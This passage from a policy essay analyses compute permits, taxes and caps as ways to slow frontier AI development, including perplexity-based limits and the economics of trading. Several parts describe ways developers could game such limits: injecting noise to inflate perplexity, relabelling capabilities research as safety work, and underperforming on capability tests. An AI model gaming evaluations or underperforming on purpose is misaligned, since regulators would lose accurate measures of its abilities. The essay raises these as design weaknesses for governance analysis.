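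Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits, especially if inspectors watch the economic zones closely, because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. But their model leaves out a drawback of charging in advance, which is that bidders can pay only for the profits they expect. If chips turn out to be twice as profitable as expected, a tax on profits collects twice as much, while a company that has already paid for its permits keeps all the extra profit. Annual permits would reduce this problem.

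The comparison with a tax is useful but covers only the distribution of income. Growiec and colleagues assume that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so their results don't show whether limiting hardware would make a takeover less likely. The permits are equivalent to a tax only if the government sells them, since free permits would raise no revenue to share.

### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to waste less computing power. They argue that the race to build bigger systems raises emissions and prices academics and smaller companies out of the field. Under their scheme, every company that uses more than a certain number of FLOP would receive free permits each year for the computing power it uses to run its models. It could sell unused permits or save them for later years. They chose free permits because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay for them.

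A company's allocation is:

permits = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured as the number of FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for how much power each FLOP should take. C is an adjustment factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. Dividing the permits by E, the power the company actually uses per FLOP, gives the number of FLOP they cover.

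Suppose two companies each have an output of 100 units, and B and C are both 1. The first has efficient hardware and an E of 0.8, so its permits cover 125 units and it can sell the surplus. The second has an E of 1.25, so its permits cover only 80 units and it has to buy more permits, become more efficient or serve fewer customers.

The formula does not fix a total number of permits, although Bornstein and Bedi present it as a cap. If every company doubles its output, O doubles and so does the number of permits. A delay in updating O, such as the two-year average that the European Union uses for its free emissions permits, would restrain companies while they grow. It would also restrain young companies most, the ones the scheme is supposed to help, because they grow fastest and have little past output to count.

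They also offer a proof that companies would use fewer FLOP. In their model a company uses x FLOP, each of which costs a to run. More compute improves its models, but with diminishing returns, so that the loss is x^−k for some positive number k. The company picks the x that minimises the loss plus the running cost, x^−k + ax, which gives:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Now let permits trade at a price b for each FLOP. Every FLOP then costs a + b, even for a company with permits to spare. The best choice becomes:

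x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

This is always smaller when b is above zero. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computation itself, use falls by about 29%.

The algebra is right, but it proves much less than it seems to. Because Bornstein and Bedi take the price, b, as given, the number of permits does not appear in the answer and determines only whether the company buys or sells. A tax of b on each FLOP would have the same effect on x. In a real market, a generous supply of permits could push b close to zero, and the reduction would almost disappear.

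The proof also treats a company's allocation as fixed, although the paper's formula ties it to output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark earns enough new permits to cover each FLOP it adds, perhaps after a delay, so growth costs it little or nothing extra. The scheme still gives companies a reason to use less power per FLOP. That may be worthwhile for environmental reasons, but it makes computation cheaper and could lead companies to do more of it.

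Bornstein and Bedi deliberately exempt training because they fear that a cap on all compute used in AI development would be harsh and unrealistic, and would damage advanced research. They also cite research that inference contributes disproportionately to AI's emissions, and note that companies like OpenAI earn most of their revenue from inference. They estimate that OpenAI's users alone account for around 10^27 FLOP a year.

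These reasons make sense if the aim is to save energy. But for anyone worried about dangerous models, training is the activity that most needs a limit. Exempting it might even increase it, because a charge on inference alone gives developers a reason to move some chips into training. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of compute for outside customers would have the opposite effect.

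### A thin literature

Bornstein and Bedi complained in January that debate and research on AI governance lack market-based methods. Little has still been written about permits for training. Of the three proposals, only Christoph's article applies to training runs, and it contains no cap, prices or auction rules. None of the three would auction licences for single runs. The survey by Growiec and colleagues cites several papers on taxing robots, chips, AI output and energy, but only *AI 2040* on permits. Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote that scenario with others, turned to a limit on each company's research share for their November plan.

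Some related proposals would put a price on AI without capping it. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres and another on the text that models generate. They also suggest that a developer could pay a deposit, refundable with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. The deposit is attractive because the refund depends on actual harm instead of compute, but it would do little about a catastrophe so large that losing the deposit hardly mattered.

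### Markets in computing power

Markets in compute are much further along than markets in permits. In July 2025 OneChronos, which runs trading systems, and Auctionomics, co-founded by the Nobel-winning auction theorist Paul Milgrom, announced a partnership to build a tradable market in computing time. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that start-ups in existing rental markets can end up with chips that lack the storage or network connections they need, or lose access when somebody else offers more. The planned market would use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on packages. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) explains that one bidder may need an uninterrupted stretch of time, while another would accept a break if someone urgently wanted the data centre.

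Compute futures fix a price in advance. Say a developer expects to need 10 million chip-hours next year and buys futures at $2.20 an hour, which fixes its net cost at $22 million. If the rental price rises to $3, the developer pays $30 million for the chips and gains $8 million on the futures. If the price falls to $1.50, it pays $15 million for the chips and loses $7 million on the futures.

Such a contract protects the developer's budget but does not limit training. Traders can buy and sell cash-settled futures on more chip-hours than exist, and a developer with no futures may still train as much as it can afford. Under a permit scheme, a developer without a permit may not do the capped training, even on its own idle chips.

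A cap would, however, change prices in these markets. A tight cap on training would reduce developers' demand for chips, so chip rents would tend to fall while permits became expensive. Plan A's cap on hardware would tend to raise rents, because it would make chips scarcer for every use, not just training.

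## What should a permit measure?

The three permit schemes proposed in 2026 count different things: risk-weighted training compute, chips and robots, and power for inference. Developers will use less of whatever a permit counts and more of whatever it leaves out, so the unit affects how they build models. Five units are plausible for a cap on training:

| Permit for | What it limits | Easiest way to adapt |
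|---|---|---|
| One run above a threshold | Number of large runs | Train just below the threshold, or make each licensed run enormous |
| A FLOP of training | Total size of training runs | Find better algorithms |
| A FLOP of R&D | Training and experiments together | Relabel research as something else |
| A chip | Computing capacity for all purposes | Move chips from customers to research |
| A level of capability | How able a model may be | Do badly on the test |

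### Licences for single runs

A regulator could require a licence for every run above 10^26 FLOP and issue a fixed number each year. Few companies attempt such runs, so the scheme would be easy to administer. But developers could train without a licence at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had paid for a licence would want to make its run as large as possible, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would need the same licence as one just above 10^26. If each licence also limited the size of the run, it would be close to a permit for a stated number of FLOP.

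The regulator would also have to decide where a run ends. Developers can resume pretraining an old model, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do. If each stage counts as a separate run, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a model this year and the same again next year without needing a licence. California's threshold partly deals with this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

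Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model reproduces much of the large model's ability for far less compute. One licensed run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could supply outputs for fifty unlicensed runs of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could add the large model's compute to the total for each small one, but would then count the same FLOP fifty times. The large model may also belong to another company that keeps its training compute secret.

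### Smaller runs, better models

Permits for training FLOP would remove the incentive to stop just below a threshold. Their main weakness is that the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

Sam McCandlish said on the social network X on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan made the same claim in an essay that day. A commenter under backslashN's post quotes McCandlish as saying that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that progress could speed up even if runs stayed the same size, as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish also said that a threshold based on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face,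 a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Most of the 2026 models may well be bigger, but they are still below 10^26 FLOP.

The statement gives no figure for any particular model, and it comes from a company with a stake in which unit is chosen. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and accepts that a lower threshold could therefore affect it more than most. But under a cap with FLOP permits, that efficiency would be an advantage, because Anthropic could train a better model than its rivals with the same permits.

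### A cap that has to shrink

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a cap of C allows a model that would originally have needed:

C × g^t

To hold capability constant, the regulator has to cut the cap to C ÷ g^t.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | What a cap of 10^26 FLOP allows after two years | Yearly cut that holds capability constant |
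|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | What first needed 6.3 × 10^26 | 60% |
| 3-fold | What first needed 9 × 10^26 | 67% |
| 6.3-fold | What first needed 4 × 10^27 | 84% |

The 2.5-fold figure is the best supported, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a doubling every nine months, which works out to that yearly rate. At that pace, a model that today takes as much compute as Grok 4 would fit under a cap of 10^26 in about 21 months. The threefold figure is closer to a guess. It comes from the commenter on backslashN's post, who thinks new pretraining methods made compute about three times as effective in 2026, but that was one batch of improvements and may not recur every year. The 6.3-fold figure would require a doubling every four and a half months, twice the best-supported pace.

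Progress may well have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs probably explain some of this, so the sevenfold figure alone is weak evidence about g. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that measures of what models can do have not accelerated as much. A regulator could reasonably start with cuts of 60% a year, but would need the power to change the rate quickly.

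Cuts of that size would soon extend the scheme to smaller developers. If the regulator limited single runs to 10^26 FLOP and cut the limit by 60% a year, it would reach 10^24 in five years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in one to two months at 25–40% utilisation, so the scheme would cover universities and small start-ups as well as frontier developers.

Better algorithms also complicate banking, or keeping unused permits for a later period. A developer that banked a permit for 10^26 FLOP for two years could use it to train a model that would take 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP today. Banked permits would therefore have to expire or lose about 60% of their remaining FLOP each year.

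### What counts as training?

Reinforcement learning makes even a count of FLOP ambiguous, because much of the computation goes to running the model. Generating a token, a short piece of text, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Suppose a model writes ten equally long attempts at a task and the developer trains only on the best one. For each token in the best attempt, generating all ten attempts takes 20 FLOP per parameter and training takes 6. A permit that covered only the training step would count 23% of the computation.

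Leaving reinforcement learning out of the measure would be a serious mistake. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's essay, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic builds from capability tests. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so small gaps may mean little, but the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is large. Epoch AI also points out that training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. A permit that counts every FLOP equally would push developers towards whichever technique adds the most capability per FLOP.

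A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. A developer short of training permits could have its models reason for longer, and the extra compute would count as inference. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers made a similar shift without any cap after GPT-4, when they did little to scale up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning instead. Requiring permits for all inference would prevent developers from avoiding the cap this way, but they would also have to pay for permits to serve every ordinary customer.

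### R&D compute

Final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each developer for which Denain and Wu give figures, so a permit for final runs alone would leave the rest uncounted. A permit for all R&D compute would cover the rest, and the regulator would not have to decide when an experiment becomes a training run.

It also slows the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. If research output rises with the square root of experiment compute, cutting that compute by a factor of 4.4 initially slows algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.1. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about 1.55-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the regulator could hold capability constant by cutting the cap 35% a year instead of 60%. This works only if the cap covers most of the world's research, since developers also learn from rivals and published papers.

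The main weakness of this measure is that it's hard to decide what counts as capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit they can't define this precisely. Running a model inside the company counts only if it serves capabilities research, not, for example, a safety evaluation. A cap could limit capabilities R&D to 20% of a company's compute, the share in their example of a slowed-down company. A developer that used 25% and reported the extra 5% as safety research would exceed that cap by a quarter.

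Developers have started to publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three public measures of pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. With a share this small, a regulator could require permits for safety research too and grant a modest extra allowance for it. That would cap the gain from relabelling other work as safety research, though it would not stop developers from using the allowance for other work.

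### Chips

Chips are simpler to count, but permits for them limit training only indirectly. A developer that splits its chips evenly between R&D and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could shift to using three-quarters of them for R&D, 50% more than before, without needing another permit. A cap on chips would also restrict useful services unrelated to training.

Chip permits would have to belong to whoever uses the chips, not whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so permits based on ownership would go to cloud companies, which could rent the same hardware to a hospital one month and a frontier developer the next.

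Chips also differ, so the regulator would need a conversion rate, such as the number of H100s that would do the same work. But the rate depends on the kind of arithmetic. According to the commenter on backslashN's post, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, whereas earlier chips usually do it twice as fast. If the regulator rated chips by their 16-bit speed, a developer that trained in 8-bit would get 2.2 times as much computation per permit from Rubin as from older chips.

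### Perplexity

The remaining option is to measure what the models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For each token in a test document, take p, the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2, or a log-perplexity of about 0.69, means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

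On OpenAI's main test data, which come from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the slope of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain fit to the 2026 models, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier slope of 0.022 a year.

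Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. A perplexity limit has an advantage over a cap in FLOP because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which lower perplexity, so nobody has to estimate g and keep cutting the cap.

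Dividing a model's total log-perplexity on a shared set of test documents by the number of words gives a fair comparison between companies. Models break text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models would appear closer to any limit because they use more tokens per word. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 160 tokens with 0.65 per token. Multiplying the two figures gives a total of 104 for each model, so they predict the passage equally well.

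Cheating is a bigger concern. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the AI Futures Project's reply (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks exist. Blending a model's predictions with 10% random noise would raise log-perplexity by about 0.1, equal to eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, without changing the model's first choice for each token. Auditors could find and remove the noise if they had access to the code. They would have more trouble with a company that replaced next-token prediction with another training method and said it had good technical reasons.

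Even an honestly obtained score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper, shows that the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 gets everything right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions in ten and 0.2 on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.17, and lower is better.

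Perplexity's most serious gap is that it does not measure post-training at all. A minimum loss of 0.90, if adopted when GPT-4 appeared, would have allowed both o1 and o3, whose losses oaoage gives as 0.904 and 0.902. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

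Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, though the remaining pace could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the original. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to the leading companies. It could easily be too optimistic, because developers under a limit would put more effort into post-training. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan thinks that shift could itself be dangerous.

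Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. In the simple version they examined, companies would train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that unused algorithmic improvements would accumulate until the limit ended. But they expect the benefit of the extra time to outweigh the faster progress afterwards, and they hope companies would add to the standard once it existed. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. Limiting that research looks necessary for any slowdown meant to last more than a few months, because perplexity now captures so little of a model's ability.

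### Could developers trade capability?

Developers could trade FLOP permits because FLOP add up. If one developer uses 40 units fewer and another uses 40 more, the total stays the same. The harm also stays the same if it depends on total compute, but it may not if it depends on the largest run. Capability scores do not add up in this way, since two models that score 140 are not equivalent to one that scores 280, and a developer that stops ten points below a limit does not offset another that goes ten points above it. A developer also uses up a FLOP permit as it trains, whereas it can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

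A regulator could publish a schedule of how many permits each score requires. For example, a model that scores 150 might need one permit, with the number doubling for every further ten points, so that a model that scores 170 needs four. Developers with eight permits between them could then build eight models at 150 or two at 170. The schedule would make these outcomes interchangeable whether or not they were equally dangerous. If the danger actually rose tenfold with every ten points, a model at 170 should need 100 permits, but the schedule would require only four.

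Issuing a fixed number of tradable licences for models above a single capability line would be easier, but developers learn a model's exact score only after training it. Pretraining loss helps forecast a model's strength, as Kaplan notes, though reinforcement learning can add a great deal afterwards. If developers bought the licence after testing, the scheme would control who may use or sell a dangerous model but not whether anyone builds it.

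It would probably be better to trade R&D compute and use capability tests to decide how much to allow in total. New Zealand manages its fisheries in roughly this way. Companies trade shares of the catch, and the government sets the total catch using estimates of fish stocks. An AI developer would likewise hold, say, 10% of each year's permitted R&D compute. If models improved faster than planned, the regulator would allow less compute the following year, and every holder's allowance would shrink in proportion. Developers would pay less for these shares than for permits that guaranteed a fixed number of FLOP every year. But with fixed permits, the government would have to buy some back or break its promise whenever algorithms improved.

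## Does trading beat a tax or an equal limit for every developer?

A government could restrain R&D compute by capping the total and letting developers trade shares of it, by giving every developer the same limit and banning sales, or by taxing each unit of compute. Economists have compared these options since the 1960s, mostly for pollution.

### Why trade makes a cap cheaper

In the 1960s, American regulators mostly controlled pollution by telling polluters what to do. Economists recommended a tax equal to the harm from one more unit of pollution, but nobody could measure that harm well. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, describes two proposals that avoid the need to measure it. Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, proposed that the government fix the total amount of pollution and let firms buy and sell rights to it. William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed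 a uniform tax just high enough to reach a chosen target. Under both proposals, politicians choose the target, and prices only determine how much each firm cuts.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose one unit of R&D compute is 10^25 FLOP. Net of chip costs, Lab A values its next unit at $(120 − q) million, where q is the number of units the lab already uses. Lab B values its next unit at $(80 − q) million. Without a limit, Lab A would use 120 units and Lab B 80. The government sets a cap of 100 units.

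If each lab gets 50 units and can't trade, the next unit is worth $70 million to Lab A and only $30 million to Lab B. If trading were allowed, Lab A could buy a unit from Lab B for $50 million and both would be better off. They would keep trading until the next unit was worth the same to both, which happens when Lab A has 70 units and Lab B has 30, at a price of $50 million. Lab A pays $1 billion for 20 units that are worth $1.2 billion to it, and Lab B receives that $1 billion for units that are worth $800 million to it. Together they gain $400 million, so the cap costs them $2.5 billion instead of $2.9 billion.

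If a and b are the two labs' values for their first unit, the gain over equal shares is:

gain = (a − b)² ÷ 4

Labs that valued compute equally would gain nothing from trade, and halving the gap between Lab A's and Lab B's valuations would cut their gain to $100 million.

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved the general result that trade in a competitive market reaches the target at the lowest total cost. Tietenberg (2003) finds it remarkable that this holds however the government first hands out the permits. If Lab B received all 100 permits, it would sell 70 to Lab A for $3.5 billion, and each lab would do as much R&D as before. With permits, the regulator doesn't need to know what compute is worth to each lab. A tax of $50 million a unit would also lead to a split of 70 and 30, but the regulator would need that information to set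 the tax in advance.

The proof assumes competition, because a firm large enough to move the price can make the result fail, as Chavez and Stranlund (2003) explain. It also assumes that trading is cheap. Baudry and colleagues (2020) begin a paper on emissions trading with Ronald Coase's advice to study a world with transaction costs. If lawyers, auditors and brokers cost $10 million for every unit traded, the labs would trade only 15 units and their gain would fall to $225 million. At $40 million a unit, they would not trade at all.

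In a race, labs may pay more for compute than it is worth to society, so even a cheap and competitive market can overstate the gains from trade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. The labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. Competition for the prize accounts for 44–65% of the extra risk, depending on how dangerous full speed is. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but the mechanism is plausible. Tradable permits let a lab buy a lead, which an equal limit prevents. Suppose $30 million of what Lab A would pay for each unit reflects business it would take from Lab B. Lab A's next unit is then worth only $(90 − q) million to society, and the trade of 20 units leaves society $200 million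 worse off.

Rich bidders can also outbid poorer ones whose projects are better. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective…?*, found that prices work better when needs differ widely, and equal rations work better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. This favours trading among frontier developers, which can all raise billions. If the cap also covers universities, it favours reserving some compute for them.

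### Total compute or the largest run

Montgomery's result also assumes that a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. In the example, trade leaves total compute at 100 units, so it does no extra harm if danger depends on the total. But it raises the largest run either lab could do from 50 units (5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's run) to 70 units (7 × 10^26 FLOP). If danger depends on the largest run, the trade may have raised the risk, and the $400 million gain does not include that risk.

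Total compute matters if the main danger is fast algorithmic progress, because every lab's experiments contribute to that progress, while the size of the largest run matters if dangerous abilities appear first in the biggest model. Both conditions probably hold to some extent, although the size of a run has become a weaker guide to the model's ability.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that danger rises with the capability of the leading model and that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. Under these assumptions, the trade would make Lab A's research 18% faster and Lab B's 23% slower. The two labs together would progress slightly less, but the frontier would advance faster. The trade could still reduce risk if Lab B were the careless one.

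Air pollution raises a similar problem, because smoke does more harm in some places than in others. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, add up the pollution that each source causes at a given place:

pollution = d₁ × e₁ + d₂ × e₂ + …

Here e₁ is the first source's emissions and d₁ is the pollution that each unit adds at that place. If one factory's smoke adds twice as much as another's where the air is worst, the first factory can buy two of the second's permits for each extra unit it emits. No fixed exchange rate is right for the largest run, because moving a unit of compute from Lab B to Lab A raises the maximum if Lab A's run is already larger and lowers it if Lab B's run is larger.

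Williams finds in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed limits can beat tradable permits when restraint by one firm is a poor substitute for restraint by another, even if the rate at which firms exchange permits reflects the expected difference in harm. When the benefit of restraining each firm doesn't depend on what the others do, tradable permits are never the best choice. So if each lab's best model is a separate danger, the government should prefer separate limits or a tax to tradable permits.

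### Keeping the largest run in check

One repair is to allow trade but put a ceiling on each run. Krupnick and colleagues recommend something similar for air pollution, which is free trade as long as no place exceeds its limit. If each lab puts all its compute into one run, the ceiling has these effects:

| Ceiling on a run | Units traded | Gain from trade | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
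| 50 units | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 55 units | 5 | $175 million | 44% |
| 60 units | 10 | $300 million | 75% |
| 70 units | 20 | $400 million | 100% |

A ceiling of 60 units halves the trade but keeps three-quarters of the gain, because the first units traded are the ones the labs value most differently. McGartland and Oates propose a stricter rule for pollution, under which trade may never make the environment worse than it was at the start. Applying that rule to the largest run would hold both labs to 50 units and prevent any trade.

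Lab A would lose less in practice, because it could use units above the ceiling for experiments or a second run. Those experiments would make its next run more capable, so the ceiling would also protect less.

A limit on transfers is cruder than a ceiling. If no lab could buy more than 10 units, the result would be the same as with a ceiling of 60, but only because the labs started equal. A lab that received 70 units free could exceed 60 without buying any. A transfer limit would also stop a lab from buying permits for many small, harmless runs. The government could instead create separate markets for large and small runs and ban trade between them. Krupnick and colleagues object to dividing pollution permits into separate zones like this because the regulator has to decide how many permits each zone gets, which requires the knowledge of costs that trade was supposed to make unnecessary.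 Separate markets also have fewer traders each, and a market for the largest runs would have very few.

Risk weights, like Christoph's multiplier, affect how much compute a lab uses by changing the price it pays. Suppose the regulator issues 130 permits and requires Lab A to hold 1.5 permits for every unit it uses. At a permit price of $40 million, Lab A pays $60 million a unit. It uses 60 units and Lab B uses 40, just as they would if Lab A had a ceiling of 60. But the regulator can choose the right weight and number of permits only if it knows what compute is worth to each lab. If Lab A's first unit were worth $140 million instead of $120 million, Lab A would use 66 units under the same weight, while a ceiling would still hold it to 60.

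Weights make more sense when developers differ in how careful they are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a regulator that can charge labs different prices for compute. In the model, helping the more safety-conscious lab generally improves safety, but not always.

### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

A cap fixes how much compute labs use and lets the price vary, while a tax fixes the price and lets compute vary. If the regulator knew everything, it could reach the same result with either. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which does better when the regulator is unsure how much cutting back will cost.

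Suppose that at 100 units, one more unit of compute does $50 million of expected harm. A cap of 100 and a tax of $50 million are then both right on average. But the labs' values may turn out higher or lower than the regulator expected, with equal probability:

| | Each unit is worth $10 million more than expected | Each unit is worth $10 million less |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 units | 100 units, at a price of $60 million | 100 units, at a price of $40 million |
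| Tax of $50 million a unit | 120 units | 80 units |

Adapted to this case, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax over a cap is:

Δ = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2 × c²)

σ² is the variance of the labs' values around what the regulator expected. The slope of marginal cost, c, is how much more each further unit of restraint costs than the last. The slope of marginal harm, h, is how much more harm each further unit of compute does than the last. (Weitzman writes C″ for c and B″ for −h.) The tax is better when c is larger and the cap is better when h is larger.

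In the example, σ² is 100 and c is 0.5. If h is 0.1, so that marginal harm barely rises, the tax is better by $80 million on average. If h is 2, the cap is better by $300 million.

The formula supports Calero's choice of a tax for gradual harms such as lost jobs, because each extra unit of compute probably adds about the same amount of harm. A cap is better when harm rises sharply past a certain level of compute. Suppose a $10 billion disaster follows if total compute passes 110 units. The cap keeps the labs below that level, but under the tax they use 120 units half the time, so the expected loss is $5 billion.

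However, nobody knows where such a point lies, which weakens the argument. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 250 units, each extra unit in that range adds a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion, or $50 million of expected harm. Marginal harm is then flat, and by the formula, the tax is better by $100 million. The case for a cap therefore requires some reason to think that danger rises sharply near the chosen level. Compute figures provide little evidence of this, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

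A better argument for a cap is that costs and harms may rise and fall together. Uncertainty about harm alone does not affect Weitzman's comparison, but a correlation between harm and cost does. A discovery that makes training more valuable to labs could also make the models more dangerous, and under a tax the labs would train more in response. If marginal harm rose and fell by $10 million along with the labs' values, the cap would beat the tax by $120 million even with h at 0.1.

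Both slopes are guesses for frontier training. Weitzman thought this kind of ignorance also favours quantity limits, because a mistaken tax can have much worse results than a mistaken cap. If a lab in a race values its hundredth unit almost as much as its first, a tax slightly below that value barely restrains it. The choice would matter less if the regulator could adjust a tax or cap continually, but legislation is much slower than AI development.

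Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the same comparison of slopes applies when several governments choose their own policies, provided the uncertainties they face are independent. Those uncertainties are unlikely to be independent in AI, because a new training method soon spreads to every country with frontier developers.

A limit on assessed risk involves a similar choice. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan points out that such a limit fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of compute do the opposite. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the hazard from the final model by a factor of 57, and development may take at most 30 months. Even with all compute spent on safety, the research takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. If it were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months,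 and the government could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator that has no idea what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. The regulator gets the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee to take part, charging nothing for each unit of research, and setting a hard quota that it can change as it learns more. A tax on each unit can fail badly because, as long as no disaster happens, the developer may become just confident enough to continue when the regulator would stop on the same evidence.

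The model has only one developer, so it does not settle whether quotas should be tradable. It does give a reason not to charge for compute below the cap, whether through a tax or a permit price. A developer that pays nothing extra for more research bases its decision to stop mainly on what it has learned, and any charge distorts that decision.

### Price floors and ceilings

A government can also combine a cap with limits on the permit price. It can set a price floor by refusing to sell permits below a minimum price, and a price ceiling by selling extra permits at a maximum price. Weitzman acknowledged in 1974 that there was no theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single quantity, but he studied those two because they are simple and familiar.

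Say the cap is 100 units, the price floor is $45 million and the price ceiling is $55 million. If each unit is worth $10 million more than expected, the government sells 10 extra permits and the labs use 110 units. If each is worth $10 million less, 10 permits go unsold and the labs use 90. When h and c are both 0.5, a plain cap and a plain tax each fall $50 million short of the ideal on average, while this combination achieves it exactly. The result is exact only because the example has two possible outcomes, but a cap with a price floor and ceiling often does better than either a plain cap or a plain tax.

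A price ceiling is risky if there may be a danger point just above the cap. If that point were at 105 units, selling unlimited permits at $55 million would take the labs past it. Selling only a small reserve of extra permits would be safer. With a reserve of four, the labs would use 104 units and the price would rise to $58 million. A price floor doesn't carry this risk because it can only reduce training. The public loses some useful research when demand is low, but the floor also guards against a cap that turns out to be too loose.

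### Taxes on AI

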